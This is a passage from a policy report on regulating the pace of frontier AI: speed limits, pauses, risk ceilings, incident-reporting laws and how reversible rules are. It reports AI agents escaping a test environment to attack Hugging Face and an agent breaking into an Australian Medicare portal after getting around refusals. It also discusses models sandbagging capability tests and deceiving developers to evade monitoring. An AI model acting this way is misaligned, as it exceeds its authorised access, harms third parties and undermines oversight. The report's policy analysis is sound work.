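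### Adaptive speed limits

In each period, a company chooses the level of its technology, which may mean how capable a system is or how widely people use it. The company can keep or raise this level but never lower it. A higher level brings society larger gains if the technology is safe and larger losses if it is dangerous.

People learn which it is by doing, as the level rises, and by waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman's model includes only learning by waiting. The two kinds of learning can also depend on each other. If a side effect appears only after many people have used a system for years, it will not show up in a month of wide use or a decade of narrow use.

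The company knows at least as much as the regulator, and it gives too little weight to the harm it does to others compared with its own gains. The regulator doesn't know how the company learns or how large this bias is.

To set the speed limit, the regulator works out the development path it would choose if it controlled the technology and had only its own information. The level on that path in each period becomes the cap. The company may develop up to the cap without paying anything, but may not exceed it. The limit is adaptive because the cap can rise faster after good news and freeze after bad news.

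Koh and Sanguanmoo judge each rule by its worst case, meaning the mix of company knowledge and priorities that would be worst for society. Their first theorem is that no rule has a better worst case than the adaptive speed limit. The company might know nothing that the regulator doesn't, so no rule can guarantee more than the regulator would achieve by choosing the path itself. The harder part of the proof shows that the speed limit always achieves at least that much, even if the company goes slower than the cap.

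A company that develops more slowly than the cap allows does not weaken the guarantee. Suppose the next advance is worth 10 to society if the technology is safe and −10 if it is dangerous, and that the company counts the whole gain but only half of the harm. Society would want to stop if the chance of danger were above one half, but the company would stop only if it were above two thirds. So a company that stops below the cap has seen evidence that would also have persuaded society to stop.

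A company may also hold back because it expects news next year and can't undo an advance. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that society gains from this kind of waiting too, since it has relatively more to lose if the news is bad.

The proof assumes that the company is more willing to take risks than society is. A company that feared lawsuits or bad publicity more than society feared the harm might advance too slowly, and a cap would not speed it up. The guarantee also protects the regulator only from mistakes about the company. If the regulator misjudges how dangerous the technology is likely to be, it will set the wrong cap.

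The second theorem assumes a finite number of technology levels. It shows that the adaptive speed limit is the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would still want to keep later, whatever happened in the meantime. Other rules with the same guarantee use the same cap but add payments, such as a reward for advancing towards it. Once the company was part of the way there, the regulator would do better to cancel the reward, because a company with bad news would then stop sooner, whereas a cap without payments has no reward to cancel. The theorem doesn't show that a cap would survive lobbying, because it assumes a regulator who cares only about society's gains and losses.

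### Risk from time and risk from progress

Slower development gives people more time to learn, but they also spend longer with each generation of models. Whether this makes them safer depends on where the danger comes from. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates two sources. (Li Gan is not the Gans who modelled AI adoption.) He writes the monthly hazard rate as

λ = [h(F) + k(F) · dF/dt] · e^(−S)

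F is the capability of the best model, and dF/dt is how fast it rises. The first term, h, is time-based risk, the danger of having a model of that capability in the world for another month. The second term is progress-based risk, the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. This risk depends on how far capability rises, not on how long that takes. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both risks in the same proportion.

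Suppose that a company will make ten advances. Each adds 0.02 to the total hazard, and each month until the series ends adds another 0.005. (A total hazard of H means a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H).) These invented figures give the following probabilities:

| Pace | Safety research achieves nothing | Safety research removes a tenth of the remaining hazard each month |
|---|---|---|
| One advance a month | 22 per cent | 15 per cent |
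| One advance every two months | 26 per cent | 13 per cent |

Going slower adds months of exposure to risk, with no benefit unless safety research works, in which case safer later advances more than make up for the added exposure.

A pause stops progress-based risk while it lasts, but time-based risk continues. The progress-based risk then returns when development resumes, so a pause reduces it only if people have used the time to make the next advance safer. Gan shows that, if the company afterwards repeats the path it would have followed, a pause lowers the total hazard when

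mA > w

where m is the rate at which safety knowledge grows during the pause, A is the hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of standing still. Early pauses easily meet this condition in his numerical scenario, because the current model is fairly safe and most of the danger lies ahead. Near the end, w is large and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce, so pausing makes things worse.

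The supply of computing power also keeps growing during a pause. A company that resumes with more chips spends less time exposed at each later level. In the scenario, this makes a one-year pause at the start slightly useful even if safety research achieves nothing. But this result assumes that progress-based risk rises only in proportion to speed. If very fast progress were disproportionately dangerous, catching up after a pause could increase the risk.

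### A ceiling on risk or a limit on delay

A regulator could promise the public that the monthly hazard will never exceed some level, which Gan calls a risk ceiling. To stop a rival from overtaking, it could also promise that no level of capability will arrive more than a set number of months later than it would at full speed, which Gan calls a development deadline.

The regulator would have to make these promises without knowing how productive safety research is. If it is weak, a ceiling leads to a longer delay, because a company must wait until its next model is safe enough. Under a rule that fixes how much computing power goes to research, the dates are known in advance, but weak safety research leads to more risk.

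Gan's numbers come from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The example covers the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that beats top human experts at almost every mental task. The group assumed that this period would last 18 months at full speed and carry a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, which a good system of risk limits could cut to about 40 per cent. It chose these numbers "for the sake of example". Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 per cent for the danger, though in answer to a different question.

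He sets the ceiling at 4.9 per cent a month for three companies together, which delays development by 12 months if safety research is as productive as the 40 per cent figure implies. The delay is 25 months if safety research is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive.

Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on how fast safety knowledge can grow. Without safety knowledge, the time-based hazard of the final model is about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers must halve it 5.8 times to reach the ceiling. At the fitted productivity, with all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total. The deadline allows 30 months, the original 18 plus 12 of delay. If productivity is below 57 per cent of the fitted value, the regulator cannot keep both promises under any rule.

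The company also needs computing power to develop the models, so meeting that condition isn't enough. Gan therefore tests a policy in which the company spends a year on safety research alone and then follows its full-speed path a year late. Computing power quadruples during that year, so the company can follow the path with an eighth of its chips instead of half and use the rest for safety. Both promises hold under this policy if productivity is at least 69 per cent of the fitted value. The chance of catastrophe at that productivity is 8 per cent, but customers get no service for 30 months.

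If the full-speed danger is lower than the assumed 75 per cent, Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion and gets the same productivity requirements. He also assumes that what researchers learn from early models fully protects people from later ones. If half of that knowledge is lost by the end, the policy needs productivity above the fitted value.

The best time to pause depends on the same assumption. If all safety knowledge lasts and research productivity stays constant, a one-year pause works best at the very beginning. Using research computing power for safety during that pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from the assumed 75 per cent to 15 per cent. If safety research instead triples in productivity as models improve, and half of early knowledge is lost, the best pause starts in month nine and leaves a 27 per cent chance of catastrophe. The AI Futures Project prefers to slow down late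 because smarter AI systems could help with safety research. The disagreement over timing is therefore partly about whether today's safety methods will still work on much stronger models.

A late pause cannot undo an earlier breach of the ceiling, however, and a ceiling on the monthly hazard can still allow a large total risk. A hazard of 4.9 per cent a month would give a 77 per cent chance of catastrophe over 30 months. Gan's policy does much better only because its hazard stays far below the ceiling for most of the period. A cap on the total hazard over the period would limit the danger more directly.

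### Does safety require slower progress?

A regulator could also require developers to do more safety research without slowing capability research, by using computing power that would otherwise serve customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares this with taking the computing power from capability research. If customers lose 11.5 per cent of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months, the extra safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe from an assumed 75 per cent to 51 per cent, or from an assumed 25 per cent to 14 per cent. The best rules Gan tested that also slowed capability research lowered the chance by less than one additional percentage point.

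These rules put most of the extra safety research early. Knowledge gained early protects against more of the hazard ahead, and customers lose less because the models and the supply of chips are still modest. The case for slowing capability research is stronger if society is willing to give up more. If customers lose 69 per cent of the value instead, the best rule that takes computing power only from customers leaves a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe. Slowing research as well can reduce this to 21 per cent.

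Competition between companies makes a limit on speed more valuable. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), three companies compete for commercial leadership, and a catastrophe caused by any of them would ruin all three. Each company counts only a third of the hazard its own speed adds, and slowing down makes it less likely to win.

A racing company would therefore accept another month of delay only if it cut the total hazard by at least 0.083. Under a common rule chosen to maximise the companies' joint profits, a cut of 0.0025 would be enough. Development would then take 69 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from an assumed 75 per cent to 6 per cent, or from an assumed 25 per cent to 4 per cent. If the rule could add no more than a year, the chance would fall only from 75 per cent to 47 per cent. The 18 months is also an assumption,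 because Gan set the strength of competition to produce a race of that length.

One company slowing down alone achieves much less than a rule that binds every company. If it slows to the pace the rule would set, its rivals cut the share of computing power they spend on capability research only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, which is about a quarter of the reduction under the common rule.

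### Pauses and calls for pacing in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each decided on their own to pause in 2026. Gan's figure of a quarter isn't an estimate of what those pauses achieved, because the companies in his model choose a constant pace and don't stop and restart. But the pauses had the same two weaknesses, since rivals could continue and models already in use still carried time-based risk.

Some people in the industry have asked for limits that bind everyone. Over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support international work on the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. Gan reports that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that slower capability gains could allow an extra year or two for safety research and testing. In *A blueprint for a federal framework*,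 OpenAI says that democratic processes, not any single company, should decide the pace.

The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026, commits them to internal controls and outside audits but does not limit the speed of development. In Gan's model, if such audits led every company to raise safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall from the assumed 75 per cent only to about 54 per cent, because the companies would race harder once the race was safer. With the same safety research under a common speed rule, the chance would fall to 4 per cent.

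### Can anyone measure and enforce a speed limit?

Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the regulator can see the level of the technology and stop a company from exceeding the cap. They don't say where the cap should be, who should set it, or how anyone would monitor it. Critics can fairly object that this leaves out the hardest part of capping development, since capability has no natural unit and a company may keep its best model to itself.

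The AI Futures Project describes four ways to control the pace, each with its own measurement problems. The table combines its proposals with Gan's account of what inspectors would have to observe.

| Rule | What inspectors must observe | How a company might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause, with all computing power serving outside customers | Whether any chips train or improve models | Prepare training data before the pause |
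| Minimum shares of computing power, such as 70 per cent for customers and 25 per cent for safety research | What each group of chips is doing | Present capability research as safety research |
| Only models at least nine months old may help with AI research | Which models do which work | Disguise AI research as exempt work, such as testing |
| Risk ceiling, such as 1 per cent a month for each company | The hazard itself | Press the assessors for a low estimate |

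Some of these problems have partial solutions. To stop companies from hiding capability research in the safety share, the AI Futures Project would make them publish the code and results of all work counted towards that share, with limited exceptions. A company that cheated would pay the full cost of the research but share the benefits with its rivals. A company might also train a model to do badly on capability tests to stay below a cap. The AI Futures Project thinks inspectors could probably detect this by training the model further on the tested tasks, which tends to reveal hidden abilities.

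The inspecting agency also needs enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework under which CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, would have to evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so an agency too overworked to meet its deadlines would impose no limit. Requiring development to stop until the inspectors finish would avoid this, but a slow agency's delays would then unintentionally determine the speed of development.

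The objection is strongest against risk ceilings, because a bad estimate is hard to correct from experience. If assessors put a company's hazard at 1 per cent a month and the true figure is 3 per cent, the chance of a year without catastrophe is still 69 per cent, compared with 89 per cent if they are right. A year without catastrophe is therefore only weak evidence that the company has kept to the ceiling.

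Rules about computing power are easier to check, since data centres are large and cloud providers can distinguish training from serving customers. But they are only loosely connected to danger, because better algorithms let a company advance with the same chips. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests starting with the computing rules and using capability tests to tighten or loosen the minimum shares. This would be a crude adaptive speed limit. Inspectors would need to notice when models are improving faster than intended, which is easier than estimating the probability of a catastrophe.

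## Can disclosure and incident reporting buy information cheaply?

A legislature that is unsure whether to regulate can require developers to report what they already know, which costs less than a full rule and is more useful than waiting. Developers see their own test results, logs and accidents long before any government does, and passing them on costs much less than discovering them again. Bullock (2026), a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, thinks reporting requirements, transparency mandates and whistleblower protections can improve security "without any significant cost to innovation". In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) call the burden on companies "negligible".

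### The value of a better-informed wait

In option terms, a reporting duty is a small cost now in exchange for a better-informed decision later. In the worked example, adopting the rule now costs 10 and waiting costs 15 − 8q, where q is the chance of learning during the wait whether the technology is dangerous. If q is 0.5, waiting costs 11, so the legislature should adopt the rule now.

Suppose that a reporting duty costs 0.5 and raises q to 0.9. Waiting then costs

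0.5 + 15 − 8 × 0.9 = 8.3

The legislature should now wait, and it is 1.7 better off than if it had adopted the rule. The gain depends on how much the reports reveal:

| q with the reporting duty | Cost of the duty and the wait | Compared with adopting the rule now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no improvement) | 11.5 | 1.5 worse |
| 0.6 | 10.7 | 0.7 worse |
| 0.7 | 9.9 | 0.1 better |
| 0.8 | 9.1 | 0.9 better |
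| 0.9 | 8.3 | 1.7 better |

The duty is worth its cost only if it raises q above about 0.69. Raising q from 0.5 to 0.6 has no value because the legislature should still adopt the rule at once. If q were already 0.7 and the legislature were going to wait anyway, an increase of just over 0.06 would cover the cost.

The gain also disappears if nobody acts on the reports. The duty and the wait would cost 15.5 if the legislature would adopt the rule next year whatever it learned, and 35.5 if it would never adopt the rule. Tewari (2026) reaches a similar result in *Pilot Early, Commit Late* for companies deciding when to install AI. A small pilot is better than plain waiting exactly when the capability it builds is worth more than the pilot costs, and that capability has value only through the later decision.

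The legislature in the worked example adopts the rule if it learns nothing, so reports can change its decision only by showing that the technology is safe. To do that, they must be complete enough that an absence of reported incidents is evidence of safety.

The reverse is true if the legislature's default is to do nothing. If b, the chance of harm after the wait, were 0.08 instead of 0.3, the expected later harm would be 8, less than the rule's cost of 10. A legislature without news would leave the technology alone, and only a report of danger would change its mind. Many real legislatures probably behave this way whatever the numbers are, since doing nothing doesn't require a vote.

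### What the laws require

California, New York and the European Union have all made some reporting compulsory. The texts are the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53; New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, whose final wording is in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*; and the EU's AI Act, with its *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), where GPAI means general-purpose AI.

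| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act and Code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Signed 29 September 2025, in force | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| Who reports | Developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model | Same as California | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" |
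| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred | 2 to 15 days after the company learns of its model's involvement |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | Same as California | No separate deadline |
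| Yearly summary of incidents | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | None in the Code |

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The amendment brought the act closer to SB 53 but kept the much shorter deadline, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Both states require reports only of a "critical safety incident", which can be any of four things:

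- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true, which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident;
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

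The first three of SB 53's incident categories cover harm that has already happened, and only the fourth clearly covers a warning sign. If thieves copied a frontier model's weights and nobody had yet been hurt, the first category would not apply. The law's separate chapter on whistleblowers has a broader definition that includes thefts causing property damage.

Both laws also require large developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million, to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. These summaries and the incident reports are exempt from public records laws. The public gets the developer's safety framework and a report on each new model, though the developer may remove sensitive details.

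The EU's duty is broader but partly less definite. Article 55 of the AI Act, which covers general-purpose models, is separate from the better-known Article 73 on high-risk systems (European Commission, 2025). Article 55 requires companies to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the Code of Practice sets specific deadlines. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It must then update an unresolved case at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The Code is voluntary, because companies may comply with the Act in other ways (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

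Neither state has yet had to publish a summary of the reports it receives, and Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, which links to the state's reporting portal, doesn't include one. We therefore can't judge these laws by the information they have produced, but two incidents from 2026 show what they would and would not have required.

### The Hugging Face attack and the Medicare portal

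From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to stay inside a test environment attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack first, on 16 July, before OpenAI knew it was involved. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). It made this public later that month.

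The attack led OpenAI to review its earlier training and testing, where it found an older incident. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending had broken into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent got around the refusals it met. The agent reached internal files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor".

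Documents tabled in the Australian parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out, allow a fairly exact timeline:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 84 |
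| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 85 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 93 |
| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it in New York | 97 |

As much as two thirds of the 84-day delay came before OpenAI had noticed the breach. Under all three laws, the reporting period begins only when the company discovers an incident or has reason to believe one occurred, so a deadline could have shortened only the last 29 days. The Code's five-day limit would have cut the delay by about 24 days. To shorten the rest, a law would have to make companies look for incidents. The Code partly does this by requiring companies to check sources such as media reports and to give outsiders a way to report problems. Without such a duty, a deadline that starts at discovery gives companies a reason not to search their logs.

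OpenAI explained those 29 days by saying it wanted to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete. It has since said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The reporting laws sensibly allow a first report to be incomplete. In California and New York, a developer can file a short report and amend it later, and under the Code a company may leave gaps in its first report if it says what is missing.

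The government was slow too. The email reached an inbox that staff checked once a day, and Services Australia did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September. Winter and Bullock argue that hiring experts and setting up secure ways to share information takes years, so governments should start before they need them. The Medicare case supports this argument. New York's law makes large developers pay for the office that will receive their reports.

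SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report either incident to California. Neither is known to have injured anyone or caused damage near $1 billion, which leaves only the category of deceiving the developer. The Hugging Face attack might qualify if the agents deceived OpenAI to escape and the attack showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Medicare agent fits that category poorly because it got past the Australian government's controls. New York's shorter deadline would have made no difference, because the definition is the same. If OpenAI did file a report in California, it would be confidential.

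The EU's Code comes closer because it explicitly mentions cyberattacks. But the company would still have had to judge the Medicare breach "serious", and its report would have gone to Brussels instead of Canberra.

Australian law probably didn't require the email either. The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, citing the broadcaster ABC, reports that government sources thought it unlikely that OpenAI had broken Australian law. Even a single late report of a minor breach can be useful to a legislature. In response to this one, the government set up a taskforce and plans to seek stricter reporting rules in an AI safety bill that it hopes to pass in early 2027.

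Fast reporting matters more to the agency that has to fix the vulnerability than to the legislature. A legislature deciding whether to pass a law next year loses little if a report arrives a month late, but Services Australia had a vulnerable portal for the whole of that month. Faster repair is a second benefit of reporting, which the worked example leaves out. If reports let agencies fix problems quickly enough to cut the chance of harm during the wait from 0.05 to 0.04, they would save 1, twice the cost of the duty, even if the legislature learned nothing.

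### When silence misleads

A weakness of any reporting duty is that companies may not comply, because a report can bring bad publicity, lawsuits and stricter rules. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's yearly revenue. New York's maximum rises to $3 million for repeat violations. Both states also require smaller frontier developers to report incidents, but these fines apply only to large developers.

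Under-reporting reduces the amount of information and can also lead to the wrong decision. Suppose that, in the worked example, a dangerous technology has an 80 per cent chance of causing a reportable incident during the wait, and a safe one never causes any. The legislature starts out believing there is a 20 per cent chance that the technology is dangerous, and then a year passes without a report.

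| If the technology is dangerous, the chance of a report is | Chance of danger after a year of silence | Expected later harm | Adopt the rule at a cost of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent (companies report every incident) | 4.8 per cent | 7.1 | No |
| 40 per cent (they report half) | 13 per cent | 19.6 | Yes |
| 0 (they report none, or there are no early incidents) | 20 per cent | 30 | Yes |

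If companies report only half of all incidents but a legislature believes they report every one, it will drop a rule that it should adopt. It can correct for this if it knows roughly how much goes unreported, so other sources of information are valuable even when they reveal nothing new. Under SB 53, members of the public can report incidents, and developers may not punish employees working on these risks for going to the authorities. Victims may also disclose an incident before the developer does, as in the Hugging Face case. But Services Australia learned of its breach from OpenAI, so a developer can sometimes expect an incident to stay hidden if it says nothing.

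A regulator can also make honest reporting less risky. The European Commission has said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, though the law firm adds that nobody yet knows whether this will hold in practice.

The table's last row also describes a catastrophe that no smaller incidents precede. A model might behave well until it was capable enough to do enormous damage, or the first person to misuse it for a biological weapon might succeed. Even perfect reporting would then leave the estimate of danger at 20 per cent, and the legislature would have paid for the duty and borne a year's risk without learning anything. Incident reports are useful for dangers that vary in scale, such as hacking by AI agents, where small breaches are a reason to expect larger ones.

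A duty to report near misses would help with some of the remaining dangers. Under the Code, companies report patterns connected with a serious incident, including data on near misses, but they don't have to report a near miss on its own. The quarterly summaries in California and New York may be more useful for rare catastrophes, since a company can assess a danger before anything goes wrong.

### Selective and sensitive reports

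Companies also choose what to put in those summaries. SB 53 covers "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a developer that made no assessment would have nothing to summarise. The law partly closes this gap by requiring large developers to publish how they assess such risks and to follow their own framework. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements. But companies still design the tests, and an accurate summary of a weak test can reassure readers even if the test reveals little about the risk. Outside audits could check for weak tests.

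Selection can make AI look worse as well as better. Incident reports contain only failures, so legislators cannot tell from them how often the technology works. OpenAI's review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". One breach in a billion runs would mean something very different from one in a thousand, so a regulator needs to know how much a company used its models and how thoroughly it searched for breaches. Neither state requires incident reports to include this information.

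Some reports could help attackers. A description of how an agent got into a government server also shows others how to get in, at least until someone repairs the fault. This is a good reason for confidentiality, and California restricts access to the internal-use summaries to staff who need them. But outside researchers can't check confidential reports or learn from them. The yearly summaries will be anonymous and combine many cases, and if only a few companies report a few incidents, the summaries may contain little once officials remove everything sensitive. Publishing the details of each incident after the affected organisation has repaired the fault would preserve more of the information.

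Reporting may also cost more than its supporters suggest, and Bullock gives no figure for the burden. Writing a short report costs little, but searching billions of runs for incidents is probably expensive, and the Medicare case suggests that the search matters most. In the worked example, a duty that raises q to 0.9 is worth having if it costs less than 2.2.

### Reports in place of rules

Calls for "evidence-based" AI policy can mean that governments should restrict AI only after they have seen it do harm. Waiting protects against rules based on bad predictions. Winter and Bullock cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, an American law on home taping that the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. But if observed harm is the only evidence that counts, the companies that hold most of the evidence can influence when regulation begins. This standard also cannot prevent a catastrophe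 if the catastrophe itself is the first evidence of harm. A broader version of evidence-based policy also accepts modelling, simulations, deliberate attempts to make systems fail, and the history of other technologies as evidence.

Reporting duties appeal to both camps. In its findings for SB 53, the California Legislature speaks of building "a robust and transparent evidence environment" and accepts that further legislation may be needed. Demanding proof of harm before requiring reports would make little sense, because the reports are meant to supply that proof.

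Legislators may treat a reporting law as a reason to put off everything else. If the reporting duty raised q only to 0.6, a legislature that waited for the results would do worse than one that adopted the rule now. A weak reporting law can therefore do more harm than none, even if it costs companies almost nothing, because it leads legislators to overestimate how much they will learn by waiting.

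New York's office must include any recommended changes to the RAISE Act in its yearly report, and California must review each year which models and developers its law should cover. These reviews prompt legislators to reconsider the rules but do not oblige them to act. A legislature could commit itself further by deciding in advance how it would respond to the reports. For example, it could pass a testing requirement that takes effect automatically after a set number of unauthorised break-ins by AI agents, or one that lapses if independent checks confirm several years without such a break-in.

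## How hard is a regulation to undo?

In the worked example, waiting can be better than acting because companies never recover the 10 they spend on the rule, even if the technology turns out to be safe. The more of that money they can recover, the weaker the case for waiting. In 2023, the White House budget office's draft instructions for cost-benefit analysis suggested using real options in "some situations", such as rules on endangered species, where the harm is irreversible. The Center for Growth and Opportunity (2023), at Utah State University, replied in *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions* that agencies rarely discuss how easily they could revoke a regulation, and that they should consider this too.

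A regulation can be hard to undo because companies have already spent money complying with it, or because there aren't enough votes to repeal it. Companies required to employ safety testers would have almost no further costs after repeal, but they must keep paying the testers if no majority will vote for it. A requirement to build a secure data centre might be easy to repeal, but by then companies would already have paid for the building.

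### Recovering part of the cost

Let s be the share of K that companies recover if the legislature repeals the rule. K now means the whole cost of the rule over its life, so s covers salaries that companies no longer have to pay as well as equipment they can sell. Only (1 − s)K is sunk. The legislature repeals the rule if it learns that the technology is safe, which happens with probability q(1 − p). The expected costs are:

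- Adopt now: K − q(1 − p)sK
- Wait: paD + K − q(1 − p)K

Waiting is therefore better only if

q(1 − p)(1 − s)K > paD

Suppose that q is 0.9. The expected harm during the wait, paD, is still 5.

| Share recovered on repeal (s) | Left side | Cost of adopting now | Cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.2 | 10 | 7.8 | Wait |
| 0.25 | 5.4 | 8.2 | 7.8 | Wait |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 6.4 | 7.8 | Adopt now |
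| 1 | 0 | 2.8 | 7.8 | Adopt now |

The choice changes when s reaches about 0.31. Even if waiting were certain to reveal the truth, the legislature should adopt the rule now if s is above 0.375.

Information is also useful to a legislature that has already acted. If s is 0.5, raising q from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the loss caused by adopting now from 8 to 6.4. So a reporting duty can accompany an early rule as well as a period of waiting.

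### Which AI compliance costs stop with the rule?

The value of s depends on what a rule makes companies buy. The table compares two invented rules for frontier developers. Both cost 10, but one mainly requires testing and the other security against theft. The legislature repeals each rule after a year if the technology proves safe.

| Cost | Share recovered on repeal | Testing rule: total | Testing rule: recovered | Security rule: total | Security rule: recovered |
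|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation staff | 80 per cent | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Security works | 10 per cent | 2 | 0.2 | 7 | 0.7 |
| Redesign of models and procedures | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Delayed releases | 40 per cent | 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Total | | 10 | 5 | 10 | 1.9 |

The testing rule has an s of 0.5, so the legislature should adopt it now. The security rule has an s of 0.19, so the legislature should wait, unless the rule would prevent harm worth more than 5.8 during the wait. It might well prevent that much harm, because nobody can take back a stolen model.

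Most spending on evaluators is on salaries not yet due at the time of repeal, so repeal would save that money, and the evaluators could move to other work. Spending on security infrastructure is harder to recover. *Sunk Costs and Real Options in Antitrust* (Pindyck, 2005) links how sunk an investment is to whether it can be resold. After a repeal, all the developers would be trying to sell the same specialised equipment at once, and few other companies would want it.

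If a rule is repealed, a company can't recover the time its engineers spent on redesign, though it may keep a better product. Repeal prevents delays to later models, but the company can't recover the sales it lost to earlier delays, and it may never regain a lead over a rival.

K should include only spending that the law adds, because a developer that would have tested its models anyway loses nothing on those tests if the law ends.

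### Why laws stay in force

Passing a law has a sunk cost of its own, in legislators' time and political effort. *The Value of Waiting in Lawmaking* (Parisi, Fon and Ghei, 2004) models this cost by treating a new law as an investment. According to Fagan and Khan's summary in *Optimal Legal Moments and Stabilization Rules*, lawmakers should delay to the extent that the cost of lawmaking is sunk, the legal environment is becoming more certain, the law's value is rising, and its immediate benefits are small.

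The bad news principle applies here too, with the legislature's effort as the sunk cost. Suppose that a law costs c to make and brings a benefit v in its first year, and that lawmakers who wait a year will learn whether it is useful after that. If π is the chance that it is, they should act now if

v > (1 − π)c

If a law costs 4 to make and has an even chance of proving useless, its first-year benefit must exceed 2 to justify enacting it now rather than waiting. Parisi and his co-authors also consider laws that produce information, for which the case for acting early is stronger.

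A frontier AI law probably costs much less to draft and pass than to comply with. But repealing it requires an effort similar to passing it, so a legislature may leave a useless law in place. The agricultural economist Klaus Mittenzwei describes a model in which governments tolerate an outdated policy for a while and then change it in a large step, because changing policy is costly. If it were free, they would adjust policy whenever news arrived.

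Existing law also gives its supporters an advantage. *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo* (Dziuda and Loeper, 2016) models players who choose repeatedly between policies as circumstances change. The last policy they agreed on stays in force until they agree on another.

Suppose that a safety rule is in force, and a cautious party and a growth party must both consent to any change. This year, both would gain 3 from suspending the rule. Next year, there is a 40 per cent chance that they will disagree, with the rule worth 10 to the cautious party and −10 to the growth party. If they disagree, this year's decision will stand. By agreeing to suspend the rule, the cautious party would therefore lose an expected 4 next year, which is more than the 3 it would gain this year, so it refuses. If there were no rule and both would gain 3 this year from adopting one, the growth party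 would refuse for the same reason.

Dziuda and Loeper show that this can lead to complete gridlock, even between players with very similar preferences, if they care enough about the future. Their model implies that a law's permanence makes it harder to pass as well as to repeal. In an earlier draft with the same title, Dziuda and Loeper (2010) found that requiring a larger majority makes gridlock worse, because more people have to agree and each of them votes more strategically.

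American agencies also face legal obstacles. To repeal a rule, or even to move its deadlines, an agency generally has to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons for changing course, as Grab and Noll explain. Wansley (2015) argues that outdated rules persist because agencies are slow, set priorities badly and find rulemaking too burdensome, though he doesn't count how many survive. His main worry is that rules stay too weak after better safety technology becomes affordable, so the same inertia can prevent agencies from strengthening weak rules as well as repealing bad ones.

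In the worked example, suppose that companies would recover half of K on repeal, but that repeal has only a 60 per cent chance of passing even if the technology proves safe. If it does prove safe, they would then recover 30 per cent of K on average. Adopting now would cost 7.84, slightly more than the 7.8 for waiting, so the difficulty of repeal alone can change the better choice from adopting now to waiting.

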